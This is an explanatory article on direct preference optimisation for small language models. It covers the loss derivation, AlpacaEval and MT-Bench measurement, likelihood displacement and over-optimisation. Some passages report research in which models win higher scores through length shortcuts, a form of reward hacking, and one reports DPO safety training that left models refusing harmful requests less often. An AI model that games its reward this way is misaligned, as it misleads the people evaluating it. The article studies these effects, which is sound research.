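# Aligning small language models with DPO variants when they lag far behind stronger models

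## What does DPO train, and what is a performance gap?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and tested it on models with up to 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

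In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) give the usual reasons for running models with under 1 billion parameters: cost, limited computing power, privacy, and quick replies on local devices. They argue that such models are especially hard to align with human preferences, and that standard DPO may not suit their typical "performance gaps". They propose changing the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and tested this on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Whether this can work depends on what the loss contains and which performance gap we mean.

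### From supervised fine-tuning to preference pairs

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

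Products of hundreds of small numbers are unwieldy, so papers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a log-probability of about −139. The letter π stands for "policy", a reinforcement learning term that here means the model in training.

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it then learns to reproduce a smaller set of good answers. Wolfe explains in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* that SFT teaches the model the format of a reply and a basic ability to follow instructions. Someone has to write those good answers, though, and Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A further stage therefore trains the model on preferences.

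That stage trains on preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w for winning, l for losing). In the original method, the SFT model generates both answers and people mark the one they prefer. In practice, developers would rather reuse public data sets, in which another model may have written both answers.

To turn these marks into a training signal, DPO borrows a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, the reward r(x,y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the two rewards:

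P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and the derivation of DPO relies on that fact.

### How reward maximisation becomes the DPO loss

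RLHF goes on from the pairs in two steps. Developers fit a separate reward model that scores chosen answers above rejected ones. They then train the policy π_θ to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying from a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. That frozen copy is the reference policy, π_ref. The policy should maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where E is an average over prompts and over the policy's own answers, and the KL divergence is the average, over the same answers, of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The constant β sets the price of straying. Without the penalty the policy could drift towards text on which the reward model is inaccurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The procedure is also expensive. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once, against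 two for DPO.

DPO aims at the same target without the reward model and without reinforcement learning. For any given reward, the best possible policy has a known form:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

This policy's probability for each answer is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of those products over every possible answer, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For each prompt, the objective equals −β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_r) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π_θ equals π_r, so π_r maximizes the objective.

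Summing over every possible answer is hopeless in practice, so nobody can use this form directly. Rafailov and colleagues instead solve it for the reward,

r(x,y) = β log [π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Both answers of a pair share one prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction. Only probabilities that the two copies of the language model can supply remain. Write h(x,y) = log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) for the log-ratio, which measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's log-probability. The DPO loss is then

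L = −E[ log σ( βh(x,y_w) − βh(x,y_l) ) ]

with the average now over the pairs in the data set. The quantity βh is the implicit reward, and the difference inside σ is the reward margin. Driving L down makes the recorded preferences as probable as the model can make them. Wolfe corrects a common misunderstanding at this point: DPO does not do away with reward modelling, because the policy itself doubles as the reward model.

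Rafailov and colleagues derive π_r by assuming that the policy can be any probability distribution over answers. A network of 0.5 billion parameters cannot represent every such distribution. The equivalence between DPO and RLHF therefore holds for the ideal optimum, but it does not guarantee how close a small network can get to it.

DPO training updates only π_θ and keeps the reference policy π_ref fixed (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). π_ref is normally the SFT model that generated the response pairs. When no such model is available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their own model on the chosen answers and freeze the result, which reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the data. In either case, π_ref is an earlier version of the model being trained and not necessarily a strong model.

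### The weight on each pair

The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does:

∇L = −β · E[ σ(−margin) · ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ]

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor βσ(−margin) sets the strength of the push. It is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the correct ranking grows more secure. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default, which gives these values:

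| Log-ratio difference, h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l) | Reward margin | σ(−margin) | Full weight, βσ(−margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.027 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |

A log-ratio difference of 10 means that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by e^10, about 22,000. Over long answers, the change per token is small. If each answer has 200 tokens, it is enough for every token of the chosen answer to become about 2.5% likelier and every token of the rejected answer about 2.5% less likely. At a difference of 40, the pair contributes almost nothing to training. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 10 has a σ factor of 0.73. These values also depend on β. With the β of 0.5 that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, a difference of 10 brings the factor down to 0.007. They report that a naive version of the method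 without the σ factor can make the model's text degenerate.

Before the first step, π_θ and π_ref are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair starts with the same factor of 0.50, whatever the quality of its answers. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, if the rejected answer's log-probability falls by more. This is called likelihood displacement.

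### Three quantities that go by the name of "gap"

Suppose a user asks why ice floats. A model of 0.5 billion parameters might reply that ice is colder than water and cold things are lighter. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, might reply that water molecules freeze into an open lattice, which takes up about 9% more room than the liquid, so that a block of ice weighs less than the same volume of water. (Both replies are invented for illustration.)

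If developers use the frontier model's replies as the chosen answers in preference pairs, the training gap is how far the small model falls short of the frontier model, whose replies it must learn to imitate or approach. The evaluation gap is how far the small model falls short of the comparison model, the system whose replies a benchmark compares with its own. This gap changes whenever the benchmark changes its comparison model, even if the small model stays the same. Pair contrast is the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers in one pair. The small model need not have written either answer.

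These quantities can vary independently. If a frontier model writes the chosen answer about ice and a slightly weaker frontier model writes the rejected one, the training gap is wide but the pair contrast is narrow. If the 0.5B model writes the rejected answer instead, the contrast on that prompt is as wide as the training gap. If the 0.5B model writes both, there is almost no training gap, and the contrast depends on how much its answers vary between samples. Yao and colleagues do not separate these cases. They motivate their losses with the performance gaps of small models in general, but the gap they measure is an evaluation gap, the difference in win rate between their model and larger ones.

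None of the three appears in the DPO loss, which contains only log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues treat this as a key limitation for pair contrast, since the loss does not account for how distinguishable the two answers are. It does not account for the training gap either. Suppose the reference policy gives the frontier model's reply about ice a log-probability of −180 and the small model's own reply −60 (made-up but plausible figures). Both log-ratios start at zero, so the pair has the same initial weight as one whose answers are equally likely. When the log-ratio difference reaches 40, the σ factor has fallen to 0.018, but the small model still gives its own wrong reply a log-probability 80 higher than the correct one.

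A training gap doesn't necessarily make DPO fail. In the original DPO paper's dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on pairs of answers written by a large, unidentified language model. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the chosen answers in the test set more often than not. Nobody measured how wide the gap was, and in the same paper's summarisation test GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive texts than people did, so the result needs some caution. But it does show that a small model can write answers that a judge prefers to the kind it learned from.

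### Measuring the evaluation gap

The word "reference" has two meanings in papers on losses and benchmarks. In the loss, it means the frozen starting model. In a benchmark, it often means the model that others are compared against. *alpaca eval*, the documentation for the widely used AlpacaEval benchmark, describes measuring wins over "the reference's outputs". Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) calls the model used for comparison a "reference model", the phrase Xiao and colleagues use for π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues use the word both ways. Calling the frozen model the "reference policy" and the other the "comparison model" avoids the confusion.

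AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions typical of what users ask a chatbot. The tested model and a comparison model each answer all of them. A language model judge reads each pair of answers in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model compared with itself scores 50%. The comparison model is text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, in version 1 and GPT-4 Turbo in version 2.

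AlpacaEval scores fell sharply from version 1 to version 2. An older edition of the AlpacaEval documentation gives GPT-4 a win rate of 95.3% and Alpaca-7B, an early open model of 7 billion parameters, 26.5%. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports 23.6% and 2.6% for the same two models on version 2. The judge changed along with the comparison model, so the stronger comparison model may not explain the whole drop. A very strong comparison model pushes the scores of weak models close to zero, which makes training methods for small models hard to compare. Among the lowest entries on the version 2 leaderboard, models of 7 to 13 billion parameters score between 1.8% and 3.5%. Version 1 spreads weak models out more, but its comparison model is far below the present frontier. Its scores are also subject to chance, since a win rate of about 35% on 805 instructions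 has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points.

The best-known weakness of the raw win rate is its sensitivity to answer length. Dubois and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and compute the win rate from the other two terms. The result, the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. Under the same prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between the benchmark's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena,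 a site where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The length correction does not address the judge's other biases, and some software omits it. The *alpaca eval* page of EvalScope, a separate evaluation toolkit, warns that the toolkit reports only the raw win rate.

A model's score depends on the judge, even when the comparison model stays the same. Dubois and colleagues had three different models judge the same comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo. An older GPT-4 scored 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. The order of the five models they compared did not change, so rankings may depend less on the judge than scores do. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as judge and text-davinci-003 as the comparison model. Neither published leaderboard uses that pairing, so a reader who saw only "AlpacaEval" beside their numbers could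 easily compare them with scores from a different setup.

MT-Bench, the other benchmark common in this literature, usually scores a model without comparing it to another. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and each question has a follow-up that depends on the first answer. GPT-4 marks each of the 160 replies out of 10, and the score is the mean. A score for a single category is based on only 20 replies. GPT-4 received 8.99, and LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model without any fine-tuning, received 2.61. Zheng and colleagues expect absolute marks like these to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes, so an MT-Bench score is hard to interpret unless the judge is named.

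A model can close much of the gap in evaluation scores while gaining little knowledge. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 good conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Their paper also demonstrates GPT-4 as a judge by having it compare two answers about how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. GPT-4 rightly marks down LLaMA-13B for repeating itself, but it praises the fine-tuned Vicuna-13B as accurate even though Vicuna's answer says such purchases may push interest rates up, when they normally push them down.

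GPT-4's verdicts match people's fairly well overall. Excluding ties, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on MT-Bench 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose with the performance gap between the two models being compared, from about 70% for the most evenly matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal. Two copies of one 0.5B model trained with slightly different losses are likely to be very evenly matched.

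## Why do small models gain less from DPO?

A new loss can help a small model only if the old loss is part of what limits it. Researchers have proposed three explanations for why small models gain less from DPO. DPO may move probabilities in the wrong direction, which a different loss might correct. A network of 0.5 billion parameters may be unable to represent the preferences in its training pairs, which no change of loss would fix. Small models may also learn shortcuts, such as writing longer answers. However, the evidence that they gain less is weaker than it first appears.

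### How much DPO improved models of different sizes

*Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of DPO's effect across model sizes. GPT-4 scored each model's MT-Bench answers before and after DPO. Mistral-7B gained 0.34 points out of 10, Danube2-1.8B gained 0.07, and Danube3-500M lost 0.02. The paper uses these results to motivate its own method, which adds a stronger teacher model to the training.

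The results in the full tables are less consistent. The tables cover four models and two sets of preference pairs, DPO-MIX-7K and HelpSteer2. Each change below is measured from the model before preference training to the same model after DPO.

| Model | MT-Bench before DPO | MT-Bench change, DPO-MIX-7K | MT-Bench change, HelpSteer2 | Win-rate change (points), DPO-MIX-7K | Win-rate change (points), HelpSteer2 |
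|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3-500M | 2.54 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.7 | −1.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 3.29 | +0.11 | +0.09 | +8.1 | +2.5 |
| Danube2-1.8B | 3.80 | +0.07 | +0.10 | +2.8 | +0.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4.26 | +0.03 | +0.25 | +7.2 | +14.6 |

The win rates use AlpacaEval's instructions, but they compare each small model with the same model trained using the authors' own method. The authors chose this comparison because a much stronger model would put small models at a disadvantage.

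The 500M model gained almost nothing on any measure. Above that size, which models gain more depends on the data and the benchmark. On DPO-MIX-7K, the 1B model gained more MT-Bench points than LLaMA-2-7B. Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B are about the same size and were apparently trained on the same pairs, yet one gained 0.34 points and the other 0.03. That difference is about as large as the difference between model sizes that the comparison is supposed to show.

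Chance could account for much of this. An MT-Bench score is the average of 160 ratings. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is a plausible guess, the average has a standard error of 0.2, larger than most of the changes in the table. Using the same questions before and after training removes some of that noise, but the tables give no error bars, so a reader can't tell how much.

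The models also differed in more than size. All of them were first fine-tuned on the same set of about 10,000 instructions with good answers, then trained on the same preference data. But they come from different families, had different pretraining, and started from very different scores. The learning rate may have differed too. Gao and colleagues give a rate of 5×10⁻⁷ for DPO on the teachers, including Mistral-7B, and a general maximum of 10⁻⁵ in their training details. If the small models' DPO runs used the general figure, their rate was twenty times as high. A learning rate that works well for one model size can work badly for another, which matters a good deal when comparing losses.

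In a later study, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained a GPT-2-scale model to detect paraphrases and to continue Shakespearean sonnets. DPO added small gains over strong supervised fine-tuning, and the gains varied by task. This agrees with the usual explanation, but the experiment had no larger model for comparison, so it cannot show that the gains were small because the model was.

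*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) points the other way. Its experiments include the SmolLM2 models, with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and they reached larger win rates than models of 7 to 8 billion parameters did. Two details help to explain the difference. The experimenters tuned every method again for the small models, because the best settings at 7B or 8B could be very different from the best ones at smaller scale. They also compared trained models with one another and with their own reference policy, so no far stronger model served as the yardstick. (They reported each method's best epoch, chosen by its win rate against the reference policy, which flatters all the methods somewhat.)

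Small models can appear to gain less from DPO simply because their win rates are measured against a much stronger model. Suppose DPO improves a model enough to beat its original version 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this multiplies its odds of beating any opponent by 1.5. A model that used to win 50% of its comparisons against a rival now wins 60%, a gain of 10 points. A small model that used to win 3% now wins 4.4%, a gain of 1.4 points. Both have improved by the same amount relative to their original versions, but the small model's reported gain is about seven times smaller.

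### The alignment tax

Gao and colleagues link their result to the "alignment tax", an older finding that a model's performance on other tasks falls after preference training. They take the term from 2022 work on RLHF by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which collects results on how alignment changes with scale, lists a tax below about 10 billion parameters and a bonus at 13 and 52 billion. It also lists a tax on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, that did not depend on model size.

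This history has limited bearing on DPO. It concerns reinforcement learning, and an alignment tax is a loss of other abilities, whereas the question here is why the ability that training targets improves so little. A parameter threshold from 2022 is also hard to apply to newer models. As *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* points out, parameter count alone is an ambiguous measure of capability because the amount of training text matters too.

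The results for LLaMA-3.2-1B allow a rough check of whether the alignment tax explains its small gain from DPO. Gao and colleagues tested the model on six standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and its average score rose from 42.00 to 42.70 after DPO on DPO-MIX-7K. The whole increase came from TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to popular misconceptions, where the score rose by 4.26 points. The average change across the other five tests was −0.02 points. Since DPO left the model's other abilities almost unchanged on average, the alignment tax does not explain why it gained so little.

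### How the loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely

The most developed explanation combines the training gap with likelihood displacement. A small model assigns low probability to a much stronger model's answers, and training may lower that probability further.

Take the earlier example about ice, with the frontier model's correct reply as the chosen answer and the small model's own wrong reply as the rejected one. Here are two ways in which training might go, with β = 0.1:

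| | Log-probability of chosen answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | Log-ratios | Reward margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −180 | −60 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | −170 | −80 | +10 and −20 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Outcome B | −190 | −100 | −10 and −40 | 3 | 0.049 |

The correct reply has become about 22,000 times more likely in outcome A and about 22,000 times less likely in outcome B. The loss and the margin are the same in both, so a developer who watched only those would think the two runs were equally successful.

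Outcome B, called likelihood displacement, is common. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures it by the average log-probability of the chosen answers over a whole data set. *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) plots DPO training at values of β from 0.02 to 0.2. In every run, the margin grew while the log-ratios of both answers turned negative. The log-ratios fell less when β was larger.

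Displacement does harm only if the probability lost by the chosen answer moves to worse answers. Razin and colleagues call it benign when the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones. They point out that DPO has often improved models on general benchmarks, which suggests that displacement is frequently benign there. So finding displacement in a small model's training run does not by itself explain why that model gained so little.

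### Why both probabilities move together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when a training step leads towards outcome A and when towards outcome B. Let g_w be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, the direction in which to move the model's parameters to raise it fastest, and g_l the same for the rejected answer. A DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l. To a first approximation, the two log-probabilities then change by

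Δ log π(y_w) ≈ C · ( ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l )

Δ log π(y_l) ≈ C · ( g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² )

where C is the learning rate times the weight βσ(−margin). The inner product g_w·g_l measures how far the two gradients point the same way. It is often large, because both answers respond to the same prompt in the same language and share many words. Lowering the rejected answer then drags the chosen one down with it. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

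Suppose ‖g_w‖² is 4, ‖g_l‖² is 16, the inner product is 6 and C is 0.1. The chosen answer's log-probability changes by 0.1 × (4 − 6) = −0.2, and the rejected answer's by 0.1 × (6 − 16) = −1.0. The difference between them grows by 0.8, so the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.654 even though the chosen answer becomes 18% less likely.

The chosen answer gains probability only if the inner product of the two gradients is smaller than ‖g_w‖², and the rejected answer loses probability only if it is smaller than ‖g_l‖². When the gradients overlap strongly, both probabilities fall if the rejected answer's gradient is longer and rise if the chosen answer's is longer. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient was often longer, and that both probabilities tended to fall when they trained Mistral-7B with DPO to summarise Reddit posts.

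They also showed which part of a chosen answer loses probability. They trained GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, to label the sentiment of short messages. When the chosen answer was the single word "Positive" and the rejected one "Negative", DPO raised the chosen answer's probability. When both answers continued with the word "sentiment", the chosen answer's probability fell, and it fell further with the longer shared ending "sentiment based on my judgement". DPO still raises the probability of the chosen word where the answers differ. For each identical word after it, the chosen answer pushes the probability up and the rejected answer pushes it down. Under the assumptions of their analysis, the downward effect is larger.

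Yuan and colleagues expect the probability of the chosen answer to rise when a model trains on a stronger model's answers. Their formulas suggest that a wide training gap, if anything, favors this rise. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) has a squared length of at most 0.02 when the token's probability is 0.9, and at least 0.98 when it is 0.01. An improbable chosen answer therefore tends to have a long gradient, which makes the condition for a rise easier to meet.

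By this reasoning, a pair that contains a frontier model's answer and the small model's own answer should be fairly safe from displacement. Pairs are riskier when other models wrote both answers, because the rejected answer is then also improbable under the small model, so its gradient is large too, and two strong models are likely to phrase much of their answers alike. This is an inference from simplified algebra, and a real network's parameters connect the logits in complicated ways, but Razin and colleagues' experiments fit it fairly well.

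### Which pairs cause displacement

In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues gave models a statement and asked for a one-word reply on whether they agreed with it. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies, then ran DPO on a single prompt. With "Yes" as the chosen reply and "No" as the rejected one, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to 0.27 in OLMo-1B, from 0.99 to 0.77 in Gemma-2B and from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B. (These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts.)

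These numbers count against the usual explanation. The chosen reply was very likely at the start, so displacement does not require a low starting probability. The biggest model also had the biggest fall. The three models come from different families, so this does not show that size makes displacement worse, but it gives no support to the idea that small models are especially prone to it. Razin and colleagues note that earlier work had blamed limited capacity, among other things, but a single prompt with a one-word answer can hardly exceed the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters.

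DPO sometimes shifted probability to the opposite of the chosen reply. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. This happens because of how the model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and a token becomes likely when its vector lines up with the model's internal state. Training on this pair moves the internal state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The two words mean nearly the same thing, so the subtraction removes much of their shared meaning, including the negation. The remaining direction may line up better with "Yes" than with "No".

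This result seems to conflict with the GPT-2 experiment, in which a one-word chosen answer gained probability. Yuan and colleagues' proof for one-word answers assumes that training changes only the model's last layer and that the internal states stay fixed. Razin and colleagues allow the internal states to change and attribute displacement to those changes.

For longer answers they derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause trouble. Let H_w be the sum of the model's internal states as it reads through the chosen answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected answer. The score, which they call CHES, is

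CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with internal states in place of gradients, and it needs only one pass of the model over the data. Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set, and trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. In all three models, the chosen answers lost more probability as the group's score rose, and gained probability on the pairs with the lowest scores. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not usefully predict these shifts. So for both the 1B and the 8B model, whether displacement occurred depended on the training pairs.

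In the most worrying case, DPO training meant to make models refuse harmful requests made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two replies to every harmful request, marked refusals as better, and trained each model on its own replies. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so the pair contrast was very low. DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. When they trained instead on pairs written by a variety of other models and labelled by people, the chosen answers became more likely and the refusal rate did not collapse.

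In this experiment, on-policy pairs with almost no training gap caused severe displacement, and off-policy pairs caused none. Low contrast between the two answers in a pair explains that pattern, while a wide training gap does not. The task was narrow, and other models' refusals may be closer to what a 2B model would write than a frontier model's account of why ice floats. Even so, anyone who blames a small model's poor results on displacement should first check how similar the two answers in each training pair are.

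### The squeezing effect

A related mechanism does depend on how improbable the answers are. Probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability the rejected answer loses must go to other answers. Suppose a model has four possible next tokens: its favourite with probability 0.80, the chosen token with 0.10, the rejected token with 0.01 and one other with 0.09. A step that only pushes the rejected token down also raises the logit of each other token in proportion to its current probability. With a step size of 1, the favourite's logit rises by 0.80 and the chosen token's by 0.10. As a result, the favourite's probability rises to 0.89 and the chosen token's falls to 0.055.

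The rejected token had a probability of only 0.01, so nearly all of the probability gained by the most likely token came from the chosen token and the remaining token. This is called the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the model already gives one continuation a high probability and the rejected one is improbable.

DPO also pushes the chosen token up. For a single token, this second push exactly cancels the side effects on other tokens' logits. The chosen logit rises by 1, the rejected logit falls by 1, the others don't change, and the chosen token's probability rises to 0.23. The cancellation breaks down in longer answers because the two answers diverge after the first few words, so the pushes act on different distributions. Pushing down an improbable rejected answer can then shift probability towards whatever the model was already likely to write.

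If frontier models wrote both replies about ice, training could make the small model's own explanation, that cold things are lighter, more probable even though it appears in no pair. This would be a drawback of a wide training gap. However, the number of parameters does not appear in the algebra. Size matters only to the extent that a smaller model gives a lower probability to the answers in the data, and a larger model from an unrelated family might do the same.

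One result for a 1B model fits this account. Gao and colleagues also tried WPO, a variant of DPO that gives less weight to pairs whose answers are improbable under the current policy. When trained on DPO-MIX-7K, LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 3.68 on MT-Bench with WPO and 3.40 with plain DPO. When trained on HelpSteer2, it scored 3.51 with WPO and 3.38 with DPO. These differences are small compared with the likely noise. Gao and colleagues report WPO only for this model, so a larger one might have benefited as much.

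### Is limited capacity to blame?

Gao and colleagues write that weak gains are "likely due to the limited capacity" of small models, which may lead to overfitting and poor generalisation. This is reasonable, because applying a preference to new prompts requires a model to tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds correct, and a small network may lack the internal features to do so. It could still memorise the training pairs, which would lower the loss without improving its answers to new questions. But their experiments do not vary capacity while holding other things equal, so the pattern of gains is the only evidence they have for this explanation.

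Poor ranking after DPO does not show that a model lacks capacity. Razin and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2024), who showed that DPO can fail to correct how a model ranks the two answers in a pair. In the ice example, the pair loses nearly all its influence on training while the wrong reply is still far more probable than the correct one. A model with 70 billion parameters that started with the same gap would have the same problem. Larger models probably start with smaller gaps, and that alone would make them rank more pairs correctly after DPO.

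The small models could evidently learn a better policy than DPO found. When Gao and colleagues trained them on DPO-MIX-7K with a teacher's guidance at every token, LLaMA-3.2-1B rose from 3.29 to 4.02 on MT-Bench and Danube2-1.8B from 3.80 to 4.40. With DPO, they reached only 3.40 and 3.87. LLaMA-2-7B showed the same pattern, scoring 4.29 after DPO and 5.08 with the teacher, so a 7B model can also gain little from preference pairs alone.

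Limited capacity can't be ruled out, though. Danube3-500M gained only 0.21 points from the teacher's richer training signal, while the three larger models gained between 0.60 and 0.82. A capacity limit could explain this gap, but so could a weak starting point or a poor match with the teacher.

Separating these possibilities would require models from one family, pretrained on the same text, trained on the same pairs and tuned separately at each size. The larger models would still begin with better answers, but they could be started from earlier pretraining checkpoints so that their initial scores matched those of the small models. If the larger models still gained more, capacity would be a good explanation. It would also help to compare the reward margin on training pairs with the margin on new pairs, since a small model that memorises should show a large difference between the two.

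### Length and over-optimisation

The remaining explanation is that a small model lowers the loss by learning something easier than quality, and length is the obvious candidate. DPO sums log-ratios over all the tokens of an answer, so a tiny uniform change per token adds up to more in a long answer. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training makes every token of both about 2% likelier. The log-ratios become about 6 and 2. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.4 and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.513, even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

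If the rejected answer is longer, a uniform fall in probability also lowers the loss, and the chosen answer becomes less likely along with the rejected one, which links the length shortcut to displacement. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one in pairs with high CHES scores, which are the pairs most likely to cause displacement.

Gao and colleagues give an example of what such a shortcut might look like in a trained model. They asked several versions of Danube2-1.8B to rewrite a sentence so that the time "twelve:thirty three p.m." appeared in digits. The version trained with DPO converted the time correctly in its first line, but then worked through a three-step method at length and gave a "final answer" with the time back in words. The version with only supervised fine-tuning gave the right sentence and a short, garbled explanation. Because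 they chose the example to showcase their own method, it doesn't show how common the problem is. Their AlpacaEval win rates are also not corrected for length, so longer answers may account for part of DPO's gains there.

The length shortcut is part of a broader problem called over-optimisation. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, so as training pushes a policy to score higher on it, the real quality of the answers can rise at first and then fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using one reward model in place of human judges and training smaller ones to imitate it. The shape of this rise and fall changed smoothly with the size of the imitating reward model. Policy size made little difference, according to the summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, though Gao et al. tried only two sizes.

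In DPO the policy is its own reward model, so the two must be the same size. With RLHF, a developer can train a 0.5B policy against a much larger reward model, but with DPO a 0.5B policy relies on a 0.5B implicit reward model. If small reward models are easier to over-optimise, small DPO models should sooner reach the point where further optimisation makes their answers worse. This would be a real effect of size, caused by the model judging answers poorly, even if it could write good ones.

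*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports experiments with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, the sizes of three models in the open Pythia family. Over-optimisation appeared consistently across the losses, the sizes and different limits on how far the policy could move from the reference policy. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* summarises the effect of size as less over-optimisation in the 6.9B model than in the 1B model.

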